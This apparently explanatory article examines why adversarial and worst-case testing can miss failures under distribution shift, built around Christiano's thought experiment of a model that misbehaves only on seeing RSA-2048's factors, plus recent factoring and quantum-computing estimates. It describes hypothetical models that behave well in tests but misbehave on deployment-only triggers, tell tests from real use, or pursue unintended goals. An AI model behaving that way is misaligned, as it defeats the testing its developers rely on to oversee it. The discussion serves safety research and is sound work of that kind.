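# Distribution shift between training and deployment as a source of failures that worst-case testing misses

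## What does worst-case testing promise, and where does distribution shift limit it?

Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a machine-learning model receives during training and testing and those it receives in use. Researchers have long studied it as a cause of lost accuracy. For example, a network that learns to spot pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays does worse on another hospital's. The more specific worry in AI safety is that a model may behave well on every input its developers tried, then do something that should never happen when it receives one they did not try. The usual defence is worst-case testing, in which developers search for the inputs on which the model behaves worst instead of measuring its average behaviour. How much protection this gives depends on which inputs the search can reach.

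### Training and deployment distributions

The training distribution is the range of inputs a model meets during training and testing, and how often each occurs. The deployment distribution is the range and frequency of inputs it meets in actual use. If students bring their coursework to a chatbot in May but hardly at all in August, the deployment distribution has shifted, even though no new kind of request has appeared. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) lists other causes: new applications, world events, newly connected tools, and privacy changes that alter which conversations a developer may sample.

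In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) call the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. A developer wants to know the model's average loss (its average error score) under Q, but has labelled examples only from P. The common solution is to weight each training example x in proportion to the ratio Q(x)/P(x), so that an input three times as common in deployment as in training counts three times. This requires what statisticians call overlap, which means that any input that can occur under Q must have some chance of occurring under P. If an input can occur in deployment but not in training, the ratio is infinite and the developer has no example to reweight.

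Lin and colleagues are mainly concerned with subtler changes that the model's internal representation of a text doesn't capture, such as a change in who wrote it. A developer has to estimate the ratio from that representation, so these changes go uncorrected. They also note that current language models remain brittle under shift and make mistakes on familiar questions that have been slightly altered.

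Many everyday shifts make forecasts only modestly less accurate. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and compared the rate of misbehaviour with the rate they measured once that model was in use. With recent conversations, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the factor was 2.44. Their worst forecast was off by a factor of 21, which they attribute mainly to an imperfect copy of the live system and much less to changes in what users asked. These misbehaviours were all common enough to count, but shift can cause much larger errors in forecasts of failures too rare to appear in testing at all.

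### Why a rare failure matters after a shift

Suppose a model fails on every input in one narrow class and on no others. Its overall failure rate is then the share of inputs that belong to the class. If the class makes up one in a billion inputs in training and one in a hundred in use, the failure rate rises ten-million-fold, from 0.000000001 to 0.01, even though the model has not changed. A test on a million inputs from the training distribution would show no failures with a probability of about 99.9 per cent, while a million inputs in use would produce about ten thousand failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026) write in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the rarity of a failure "is often relative".

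Shift is easy to confuse with scale, which can also bring out rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, the model in the example would fail about once a day with no shift whatever. With the shift it would fail ten million times a day. Williams and colleagues give a similar warning about their own method: a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. (The chance that it does is roughly one in ten.)

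Scale and distribution shift need different remedies. If scale is the only problem, a developer can draw a bigger sample or extrapolate from a small one, as Jones and colleagues do. Their method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If the distribution shifts, a bigger sample from the training distribution no longer represents deployment. In the example above, a billion more training inputs would include about one failure, and the developer could not use them to estimate how common that class of input will become.

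### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

An average-case guarantee limits how often or how badly a model fails on average over a stated distribution. Developers get something like this guarantee when they penalise bad behaviour during ordinary training. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger calls it fairly weak because it holds only when there is no distribution shift.

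A worst-case guarantee means that no input in a specified set makes the model behave unacceptably. The guarantee still holds if some of those inputs become ten million times more common. This makes worst-case testing attractive as an answer to distribution shift, because a developer who actually had the guarantee over a wide enough set would not need to predict the deployment distribution.

Not every system needs worst-case testing. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes settings, where a catastrophic outcome is possible and worst-case performance matters. When stakes are low, developers can let a shift happen, collect the new inputs and retrain, accepting a period of poor performance. In a high-stakes setting, a single failure can do irreversible damage before developers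 have a chance to retrain.

Nobody can guarantee that a useful model will never make mistakes, so a worst-case guarantee has to cover a narrower class of failures. Hubinger follows Christiano in asking that the model always behave acceptably, with "acceptable" defined to meet two conditions. A model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average should be good enough for its developers, and requiring it to always behave acceptably should not make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest therefore count as acceptable, but deceiving the people in charge would not. Testers also need some way to recognise unacceptable behaviour when it occurs.

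### Benign and malign failures

Christiano drew a related distinction in 2018 between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the system encounters a novel situation that it cannot handle well. It may act erratically, or an attacker may exploit the weakness. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. For example, a delivery robot that stops in its first snowfall has failed benignly. If it instead drives skilfully through the snow to the nearest crowd, because customers in training always stood in crowds, the failure is malign, though harmless in this case.

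Christiano thought that removing benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. He was more hopeful about malign failures, which he considered less likely and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case. He admitted that the line between the two is blurry. For example, a system might predict what a person wants and then search for the strategy that best satisfies that prediction. A small error in the prediction looks like ignorance, but it makes a capable search work against what the person actually wants.

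Hubinger describes the mechanism of malign failure under distribution shift as capability generalising without the objective. A model may learn an internal procedure for planning, along with a goal that coincided with the intended one on every training input. On new inputs, the planning still works but the learned goal no longer matches the intended one. Developers can detect a confused model by its drop in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, but a model whose skills carry over perfectly may look robust by that measure and still be dangerous.

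### The adversarial training loop

Adversarial training uses worst-case testing to improve the model. It repeats two steps, which Ziegler and colleagues summarize as generating examples that make the model fail and then training on them.

1. An adversary, which may be a person, a search program or another model, looks for an input on which the model behaves unacceptably.
2. An overseer, human or automated, judges whether the behaviour really was unacceptable.
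3. The developers train the model on that input, with a penalty for the bad response.
4. The adversary searches again, because the model has changed and may now fail somewhere else.

The loop ends when repeated searches find no more failures. Ordinary training tries to minimize the average loss over P, while adversarial training tries to minimize the maximum loss over a set of inputs. Nobody can compute that maximum for a model of any interest, so in practice developers use the worst input the adversary found. The guarantee holds only to the extent that this input is as bad as the worst one in the set.

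Worst-case testing cannot check every input. The small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens (words and fragments of words), which gives more than 10^140 possible inputs of thirty tokens. Testers therefore have to search selectively, which leaves some inputs untested. Wu and Hilton report that robustness generally transfers weakly between search methods, so a model that has learned to withstand one kind of attack may still fail under another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) argued that greater capability had not solved the problem, since game-playing systems that were superhuman on average remained highly vulnerable to an opponent that looked for their weaknesses.

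Christiano's 2018 objection applies to any search method. He argued that however hard testers work, some failures will probably escape them and later occur in the world. He asked readers to suppose that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year of searching would then yield about two dozen failures, and a thousand times as much effort would add only ten more. The formula is an illustration, and he gave no measurements to support it. But if failures become harder to find in anything like this way, a world many times more complex than the training procedure will produce failures that testers cannot find, simply because so much more happens in it.

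### Three reasons why a search misses a failure

Random testing can miss a failure because the inputs that cause it are too rare to turn up in a sample. Directed search has an advantage here. Wu and Hilton picked outputs that their models produced with a probability between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to find much. Methods that used the model's gradients (which show how a change of input would alter the output) to steer towards the rare output estimated these probabilities clearly better than sampling did. But Parulekar and Liu, using the same set-up, report that for the rarest outputs this kind of search often finds no triggering input. Still, when rarity is the only obstacle, testers can make progress with more effort and better search methods.

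A failure can also lie outside the set of inputs that the adversary searches. Testers who ask only single questions will not find a failure that needs a long conversation, and testers who work without a web browser will not find one that needs a web page. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations have this limit, since replaying old conversations will not reveal the risks of new abilities that those conversations do not call upon. The inputs in the set may also share a feature that nobody chose. When the same team asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classed as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, against 5.38 per cent of those from real conversations. If a model behaved badly only on inputs that do not look like tests, no search among inputs that do would find the failure. The remedy is to widen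 the set, which is often expensive and requires someone to notice what is missing.

Neither remedy helps when nobody can yet construct the input. Hubinger mentions future situations that no one can predict in complete detail. Cryptography provides clearer examples. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a fixed-length string that is easy to compute. The probability of a particular hash is easy to state, but finding an input that produces it is infeasible. In Christiano's thought experiment, the input could become available later. A model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is publicly known to have factored.

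This obstacle is the hardest of the three because the tester may know exactly what to look for and still be unable to produce it. Widening the set of possible texts doesn't help, since the input already belongs to it, and a more determined adversary faces the same unsolved computation. Reweighting fails too, because the input has practically zero probability in training, yet it may become as common as any other news after someone publishes the factors. Until then the loop has no example to train on, and its search finds nothing whether or not the model would fail.

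## How can a model fail on an input that no tester can construct?

The model in Christiano's thought experiment behaves badly if its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and well otherwise. A computer can check a proposed factorisation almost instantly, but nobody has a practical way to find one, so testers cannot construct an input that triggers the bad behaviour.

### Checking a factorisation and finding one

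For example, checking that 3233 is the product of 53 and 61 takes one multiplication. Someone who has only the number 3233 has to search for the factors. The simplest method is to divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The search never needs to go past 56, because the smaller of two factors can't exceed the square root of their product, which here is about 56.9. The sixteenth prime, 53, divides 3233 exactly, so the search takes sixteen divisions.

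The gap grows with the length of the number. RSA-2048 has 617 digits, and two factors of equal length would have about 309 digits each. Multiplying them by the school method takes roughly 95,000 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop finishes in a tiny fraction of a second. Factoring the number by trying every prime up to its square root would take more than 10^305 divisions.

Mathematicians have much better methods than this, but they still require a lot of computation. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from the same series of public challenges. He used a known algorithm, the general number field sieve, which collects billions of numerical relations and combines them into a factor. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), at an equivalent cost of about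 $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that a 2048-bit number such as RSA-2048 would take roughly ten billion times as much effort. Together, these figures imply that a million of these processors would need more than 130,000 years. Cook warns that his estimate assumes current factoring algorithms and no sufficiently powerful quantum computer.

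Lu announced his result by posting 130 digits and the words "divides RSA-260". He said almost nothing about his method at first and published the technical details six days later. But as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains, anyone could confirm the factor by doing the division, without waiting for the details or trusting Lu. A model that checks for factors can confirm one the same way, wherever the digits come from.

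### What a tester who understands the model still lacks

Suppose a tester has decoded the model completely and can read its rule:

1. Look through the input for pairs of whole numbers greater than 1.
2. Multiply each pair.
3. If a product equals RSA-2048, behave unacceptably. Otherwise, behave acceptably.

This rule contains RSA-2048, which is public, but not its factors, because the model can recognise them without storing them. The developer and the tester don't have the factors either. If the rule relied on a stored password instead, the tester could read it out of the model and type it in. With a backdoor, which is a trigger that someone has deliberately put into a model, the person who planted it usually knows what input will set it off.

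A harmless twin of this model, without the rule, would give the same output on every input that anyone can currently construct, so no behavioural test on those inputs can tell the two models apart.

A tester who understood the model this well would still have good reason to reject it. In *low vs high stakes alignment*, awestover discusses a similar rule, under which a model kills everyone if it receives the solution to a hard logic puzzle, and argues that people can legitimately object to the rule even if they can't solve the puzzle. The tester could also edit the model to replace RSA-2048 with 3233, then enter the factors 53 and 61 to see what it does. But both responses depend on having found the rule inside the model, and a search over inputs doesn't reveal it. Christiano assumes the tester understands the model perfectly to show that the search would fail even then. Real testers usually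 understand far less, and may have little evidence besides a search that found nothing.

A developer tests for a limited time with a limited budget, but after release anyone can look for the factors for as long as the model remains in use. Researchers use factoring records to decide how long encryption keys should be, as UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* explains, and enthusiasts have continued with the RSA challenge numbers long after the prizes ended. They may also gain tools that no tester has today. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a quantum computer that could factor 2048-bit numbers with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits (the machine's basic hardware units), though nobody has built one. Only one person has to succeed, because the factors can then be copied into other inputs with almost no effort.

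RSA-260 has already gone through this change. In August 2026, a tester who wanted to check a model for an RSA-260 trigger would have needed several hundred thousand dollars' worth of computing. Today a tester can copy both factors from Cook's page. Whether a tester can construct an input therefore depends on the date and the tester's budget, and it can change suddenly.

### Conditions that are easier to check than to generate

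In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger generalises the example to any condition that is easier to check in a given input than to satisfy by making an input. One such condition, used by awestover, is that the input contains a solution to a logic puzzle. The puzzle is a long formula, and a solution sets each variable to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting the values, but a search through all the combinations doubles in length with each extra variable, and 300 variables give about 2 × 10^90 combinations. A formal proof of an unproved conjecture would also work as a trigger, since a computer can check it line by line even when nobody knows how to write one.

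These conditions differ in whether an input that satisfies them is certain to exist and in how much the model can verify. The table compares three of them.

| Condition | Does a satisfying input exist? | What a tester can forge | What the model can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factors of RSA-2048 | Yes, certainly | Reports that someone has found them | The factors themselves, by multiplying |
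| A date after release | Yes, once the date arrives | The date and, with more work, the news around it | Only whether the date fits the rest of the input |
| An input whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros | Almost certainly, but nobody has proved it | A claim that such an input exists | The hash itself, by computing it |

Mathematicians can prove that a number has factors without finding any. By a theorem of Fermat's, if 3233 were prime, dividing 2^3232 by 3233 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 1581, so 3233 must have smaller factors, although the calculation doesn't show that they are 53 and 61. Computers can run this kind of test very quickly on RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, which is how we can be certain that it has factors too.

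Testers can't produce the factors of RSA-2048, but they can easily write fake news that someone has found them, and false or unsupported claims also circulate without their help. Tom's Hardware's *Scientist Claims Quantum RSA-2048 Encryption Cracking Breakthrough* covered a 2023 claim, doubted by other experts, that a smartphone could break this type of encryption. In November 2026 Elon Musk said he had heard from several people that an AI laboratory might have broken it, although no laboratory had publicly demonstrated this, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The German government's information security office had its experts investigate the reports, according to iDNES.cz's *Hroutí se ochrana velké části internetu?*. Lu's 130 digits needed no such investigation. By writing a fake article, testers can discover today whether a model misbehaves when it reads that someone has broken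 RSA-2048. But neither the article nor the rumour will trigger a model that misbehaves only after checking the factors by multiplying them.

Even a real weakness in RSA encryption might not produce the factors of RSA-2048. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes an attack that reduces the work needed against a 2048-bit key from 2^112 operations to 2^90, but only for one variant of RSA, and the attacker has to send billions of queries to a device that holds the private key. No such device exists for RSA-2048 because it is a challenge number, not a working key.

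The trigger is unforgeable only if the model checks it exactly. Suppose a model looking for the factors of 3233 examined only the first digit and the last two digits of the product. A tester could set it off with 57 and 69, whose product is 3933. Likewise, a tester can quickly construct two 309-digit numbers whose product has the same first hundred and last hundred digits as RSA-2048. A model that can run a program could easily do the full multiplication, but a language model working without tools might make mistakes or rely on a shortcut that testers could exploit.

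Hubinger suggests the date as a simpler condition. If the training data includes a lot of web text, the date is an obvious way to tell training from deployment. It is also much easier to fake, since a tester can type "14 March 2031" into a prompt or change a computer's clock. The model can only check whether the date agrees with details in the input such as news stories, prices and software versions, because it cannot verify a date by calculation. A tester can invent those details too.

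A digital signature would make a date harder to fake. A model might accept a dated news page only if the publisher had signed it with its private key. A tester working alone couldn't produce such a page, but the publisher could help by signing one with a future date. Nobody could help a tester produce the factors of RSA-2048 unless they had already found them in secret.

SHA-512 converts any input into a string of 512 bits, so it has 2^512 possible outputs, or about 10^154. The outputs look random, and there are vastly more possible inputs than outputs, so some input almost certainly produces 512 zeros. Nobody has proved this, because SHA-512 is a fixed procedure that could conceivably never produce that string. The model can check whether an input produces it by computing one hash, but finding such an input by trial and error would take around 10^154 attempts.

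This uncertainty makes it harder to decide which triggers should count against a model. A model that would misbehave only if it saw a number that is both odd and even is harmless, because no such number exists. An overseer might therefore ask for proof that a condition can be satisfied before penalising a model for it. That policy would still penalise the RSA-2048 model, since anyone can prove the factors exist, but it would excuse the model that waits for the all-zero hash. This problem matters when testers work with pseudo-inputs, which are descriptions of inputs they can't make.

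The hash condition is also less dangerous in practice. An input that nobody can find before release may well never be found afterwards, in which case the model never fails. A trigger causes harm only if testers can't produce it and it eventually appears after release. RSA-2048 is a good example because it plausibly meets both requirements.

### Is the example contrived?

Christiano himself presented the example as a silly one, chosen for its simplicity. Critics can object to it on two separate grounds.

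One objection is that ordinary training would never produce such a model. Developers have no reason to reward a model for recognising the factors of RSA-2048, and a rule that never activates in training doesn't improve the model's score. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) sums up this kind of objection as "SGD is not a cryptographer", where SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model in small steps. The paper responds to mathematical results about hidden triggers that are impossible to defend against. Those results assume that an attacker designs the trigger, but the paper hypothesises that ordinary safety training could have a similar effect without an attacker. The RSA-2048 example can't settle whether ordinary training could produce such a model, because it starts with a model that already has the rule.

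The other objection is that the example has little to do with the changes that models encounter, such as elections, new software and rising prices. Defenders reply that it is the most extreme of many future events that developers can't simulate. For instance, nobody can use today's computers to fully simulate a world with much more powerful ones. In most such cases, a developer can hope that a better simulation would solve the problem. A developer can't hope for that with RSA-2048, so a safety method that handles it should also handle milder cases.

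In *My research methodology*, Christiano explains why he takes unlikely cases seriously. Most techniques for preventing serious misalignment depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalise. He would prefer a training method that works however those facts turn out, so that nobody can tell "any plausible story" in which it leads to serious misalignment. By that standard, a single counterexample, even an unlikely one, shows that adversarial training gives no guarantee by itself.

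The scenario does have to be plausible, however, and critics may find it implausible that a model would fail only once someone has factored a number. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model also needs to know how likely it is to contain such a trigger, and the thought experiment gives no estimate. It is a strong reason not to treat a search that finds no failures as proof of safety, but it gives little reason to expect any given model to fail.

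### Which features carry over to ordinary events

Some kinds of text don't exist before an event and become common after it. No genuine news report names the winner of an election before it takes place, but thousands do the next day. Reports of new laws, products and wars also follow this pattern, and a developer who samples real text from before the event will find no examples of these reports.

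Most ordinary events are much easier to fake, though. If an election has four candidates, testers can write four articles, each announcing a different winner, and try them all. The articles only have to convince the model some of the time. If a model accepts one fake in a hundred as real and then misbehaves, 300 independent fakes will expose it with a probability of about 95 per cent. But no number of fakes will expose a model that checks the factors of RSA-2048 by multiplying them correctly.

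The assumption of independence matters because if all 300 articles share the same giveaway, such as a writing style that real newspapers don't use, the whole set may reveal no more than a single article would. This is a realistic concern because the model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues easily recognised conventional tests. Replaying real conversations avoids many of the giveaways, but recordings can't include mentions of an event that hasn't happened yet.

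A model that relies on ordinary evidence also faces a trade-off. If it misbehaves whenever the evidence for some event looks fairly good, testers can fool it. If it waits for overwhelming evidence, it will also stay harmless through much of its real use. For example, someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet in 2031 may give the model hardly any evidence of the date. A model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 avoids this trade-off because one correct pair of numbers is conclusive.

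Simulating next year convincingly is harder when the model has access to the web, because the tester has to prepare every page the model might open, while the model needs to find only one mistake. As with factoring, checking is easier than generating, but here the difference comes from labour and money, so a better-funded tester can fake more pages. The model can also mistake a real page for a fake one.

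Ordinary events are in one respect harder to handle than RSA-2048, because testers may not think of them. People have already thought of RSA-2048, so a developer can put it on a list and test the model on the day someone publishes the factors. A developer in 2018 could have written a convincing article about a worldwide pandemic that closed schools and offices, but would have needed a reason to think of it. This weakens the claim that any method that copes with RSA-2048 will cope with milder cases. A method that works for every condition testers can describe would solve the RSA-2048 problem but could still miss an event that nobody thought to describe.

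The closest everyday equivalents may be conditions that a model can check by acting. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it controls a large amount of money. A false bank balance may be enough to expose a careless model, but a more careful one could place an order and see whether the goods arrive. The tester would then have to supply real goods or fake every sign of their delivery. The more thoroughly the model checks, the more real power the tester has to give it, until the test is nearly as dangerous as deployment.

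## Which conditions appear only after release, and when might a cryptographic break come?

The factors of RSA-2048 are an extreme case of a condition that appears only after release. Developers can foresee or imitate most other such conditions to some degree, though this often takes considerable resources.

### Six conditions compared

| Condition | Can developers foresee it? | Can a test imitate it? | Can the model verify it? |
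|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and news after the training data ends | Dates, yes. News, only in outline | Yes, with invented dates and articles | Only by looking for inconsistencies |
| New tools and permissions | Mostly, if the developer controls access | Yes, in a closed copy of the system, unless nobody has built the tool yet | Partly, by using the tool and checking its effects |
| Longer tasks | Yes | Yes, but a full trial takes as long as the task | Partly, since testers can invent the record of earlier work |
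| Interaction with many other AI agents | In general, but not which agents or what they will do | Partly, with agents that already exist | Hardly, since testers can play the other agents |
| New scientific results | The questions, often. The answers, rarely | False results, yes. True ones, only after someone finds them | Proofs and calculations, often. Experiments, rarely |
| A cryptographic break | Yes, but not its date | News of a break, yes. The factors of RSA-2048, no | Yes, by multiplying the factors |

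Developers have the most control over new tools. If a model could only read a mailbox in testing and a developer now wants it to send messages, testers can try this first with a dummy mailbox. Developers have less control once customers connect their own tools.

Longer tasks are hard to test mainly because they take so much time. If a model goes wrong only in the hundredth hour of a job, a thousand full trials take 100,000 hours of running time. Testers can avoid most of this by starting the model at hour 99 with an invented record of its earlier work, but the record has to be convincing.

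Groups of agents quickly become too numerous to test. Ten kinds of agent can form 45 pairs and 252 groups of five, and varying their instructions adds more cases. Testers also can't include the agents that other companies will build next year.

New scientific results are the closest match to the RSA-2048 example. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), the AI model Claude Fable recently disproved the three-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about which polynomial functions have an inverse. Mathematicians normally disprove such a claim with a counterexample, which others can check by calculation. Suppose an earlier model had a rule to misbehave when it saw a counterexample to this conjecture. Its testers could not have produced one and would not have known that one existed.

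How well a hash hides a trigger from testers depends on how hard the hashed text is to guess. In November 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted the hash of an unpublished paper's title so he could later prove he had already seen the paper. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) recounts that less than an hour later, Michael Debono posted a title that produces the same hash. Nobody has a practical way to reverse that kind of hash, so he had presumably guessed the title or obtained it from someone.

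### A break as a signal and as an opportunity

A cryptographic break can act as a signal that an AI model detects in its input and reacts to, as with the model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048. A break can also let someone do what was previously impossible, and a system can then fail even if it has no trigger condition or hidden goal.

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an AI agent to run its servers. The agent follows every instruction that carries the company's digital signature and rejects all others. The signatures use RSA with a 617-digit number, which this example replaces with 3233 for simplicity.

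1. The company picks two secret primes, 53 and 61, and publishes their product, 3233, along with a second number, 17.
2. It multiplies 52 by 60, which gives 3120, and looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 17 and divided by 3120. The answer is 2753, which is the company's private key.
3. To sign an instruction, the company's software first condenses it into a number, say 2790. It raises 2790 to the power 2753, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder, 65. This is the signature.
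4. The agent's software raises 65 to the power 17, divides by 3233 and gets a remainder of 2790. That matches the instruction, so the agent obeys.
5. A tester without the private key tries thousands of harmful instructions with made-up signatures. With a key of realistic length, every one of them fails the check and the agent refuses them all. The tester correctly reports that the agent resists forged instructions.
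6. Years later, an attacker finds a practical way to factor the company's public number. The attacker repeats step 2, signs an instruction to delete the backups and sends it. The signature passes the check and the agent deletes them.

The model is the same in steps 5 and 6. Someone inspecting its internals would find only the rule the company wanted, which is to obey signed instructions. The company had assumed that nobody else could sign them, which is no longer true.

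Testers can simulate this failure in advance because the company has its own private key. They can sign the instruction to delete the backups, send it to a copy of the system, and see how much damage a forger could do. The test won't show when forgery will become possible, and testers may never think to run it if they assume that any signed instruction is legitimate.

Business Standard notes that some systems use RSA signatures to verify software updates, so a forger might be able to replace the agent's software as well as fake individual instructions. A break could also give new options to a model that does have an unintended goal. If such a model behaves well only because it can't get past a cryptographic lock, testers may wrongly conclude that it would behave well without the lock.

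### Why the opportunity may come before the signal

Publishing the factors of RSA-2048 would show that somebody has a method powerful enough to forge the company's signatures. The factors alone would not let anyone forge them, because the company's key is a different number. But a person or government with that method might use it on real keys and never publish anything.

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that intelligence agencies have tended to keep cryptographic breaks secret, and that a laboratory that found one might have to do the same. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, gives a historical example. In 1917 British codebreakers read a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The British wanted to show it to the Americans without revealing that they could read German codes, so they made the leak appear to come from the Mexican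 telegraph company. If someone kept a factoring method secret, a company's AI agent could be open to forgery for years, while a model that becomes harmful only once the factors are published would remain harmless.

Forgers may not need to factor the key. The attack on unpadded RSA mentioned earlier produces valid signatures without revealing the private key. (Padding is extra data that software adds to a message before signing it.) According to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026), the researchers carried out the attack against a 1024-bit key in a few months, using the equivalent of about 1,380 years on one processor core. Factoring the same key would take an estimated 500,000 to a million core-years.

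The most common signature schemes always add padding, which makes the attack impractical against them. But Tom's Hardware lists code-signing systems and hardware security modules, which store private keys, among the equipment that uses the vulnerable variant. A company that tracked only the factoring records could therefore miss the discovery that exposed its agent.

### The record for classical computers

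In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number, using about 2,700 core-years, according to UC San Diego. This remained the record for RSA challenge numbers until Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 in September 2026. Sixteen days later, Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with help from the company's Claude model and up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker. As of early December, RSA-896 was the largest RSA challenge number that anyone had publicly factored.

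Both records came from better engineering, and Birch stresses that neither involved new mathematics. For RSA-260, AI coding agents helped Lu write and optimise the graphics-processor code and organise the computation. Root.cz reports Lu's estimate that the work made sieving, the most expensive stage, about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known methods. The main computation took about two weeks.

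The record has risen by 67 bits in about six and a half years, or roughly ten bits a year. At that rate, classical computers would not reach 2,048 bits for more than a century. But this projection assumes gradual progress, and a new algorithm could invalidate it.

With the best methods known for classical computers, the work of factoring a number grows faster than any fixed power of its length. A polynomial-time algorithm would limit that growth to a fixed power. In November 2026 people began to discuss rumours that OpenAI or Anthropic had found such an algorithm. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentioned the rumours in a comment on his blog, said he didn't know whether they were true, and later struck the comment out. Neither company has published such an algorithm, and even if one exists, it might be too slow to use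 on real RSA keys.

### Estimates for quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could factor RSA-2048 with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Researchers have since tried to work out how large it would have to be. Physical qubits are error-prone, so most designs combine many of them into each logical qubit, which is far more reliable.

Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that the task would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, lowered the estimate by a factor of twenty. Part of the reduction came from using more computation to make the machine smaller. The new method needs about 1,400 logical qubits, compared with about 6,200 by the 2019 formula, but about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates (a basic operation on three qubits), compared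 with about 2.6 billion.

Several designs from 2026 use fewer qubits still. Webster and colleagues store many logical qubits in a single block, which requires connections between qubits that are not neighbours. A design in a March preprint, covered in Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits*, uses individual atoms held by lasers and takes much longer to run. The French company Alice & Bob uses "cat qubits", which suppress one of the two main kinds of error in the hardware itself. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* gives the company's figures for a small machine, and Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) gives its figures for a faster version spread over ten machines.

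| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to factor RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | Depends on the speed and error rate of the hardware |
| Atoms held by lasers, March 2026 (Live Science) | 26,000 | About seven months |
| Alice & Bob, small version, autumn 2026 (UA.News) | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
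| Alice & Bob, fast version, autumn 2026 (Chip.pl) | 610,530 | About 75 minutes |

Chip.pl points out that the designs behind these figures use different kinds of machine and rest on different assumptions. The figures therefore do not mean that quantum hardware has become almost a thousand times better since 2019. The small Alice & Bob design assumes that each qubit will go a hundred years between bit flips, one type of error. The company's researchers have reported an average of 44 minutes, which is more than a million times shorter.

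This gap matters less than it seems to, because the estimate rises only to about 45,000 qubits if bit flips occur about once an hour. The company would still have to make tens of thousands of qubits work together with bit flips that rare. Its analysis has not yet passed peer review, and the company has a commercial interest in the result.

Machines with fewer qubits may also be slower. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) acknowledges that dense error-correcting codes could bring the requirement below 100,000 qubits, but argues for several hundred thousand because decoding errors would slow the smaller machine considerably.

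Nobody has built a machine close to any of these designs. In *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, Jacobs gave IBM's 1,121-qubit Condor as an example of the hardware that existed in 2025. Caltech engineers have since held 6,100 atoms in a single array, according to UA.News, but the array is not a working computer for this purpose. Gidney's design would also have to run for about five days without interruption.

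Companies' plans give a rough idea of when a cryptographic break might come. IBM aims to build a 100,000-qubit machine by 2033, and Quantinuum plans a fully error-corrected computer by 2029, though not necessarily one large enough to factor RSA-2048. If IBM keeps to its schedule and a design like that of Webster and colleagues works on its hardware, someone could factor RSA-2048 in the 2030s, though either step could take much longer.

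A better algorithm could also bring the date forward without a change in hardware, as Gidney's did in 2025. Michael Murphy of the security company Arqit made this point in Computer Weekly's *Noisy quantum hardware could crack RSA-2048 in seven days*. He expects progress to come in large, unpredictable steps and advises organisations to start replacing vulnerable encryption instead of guessing the date.

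### What AI systems contributed in 2026

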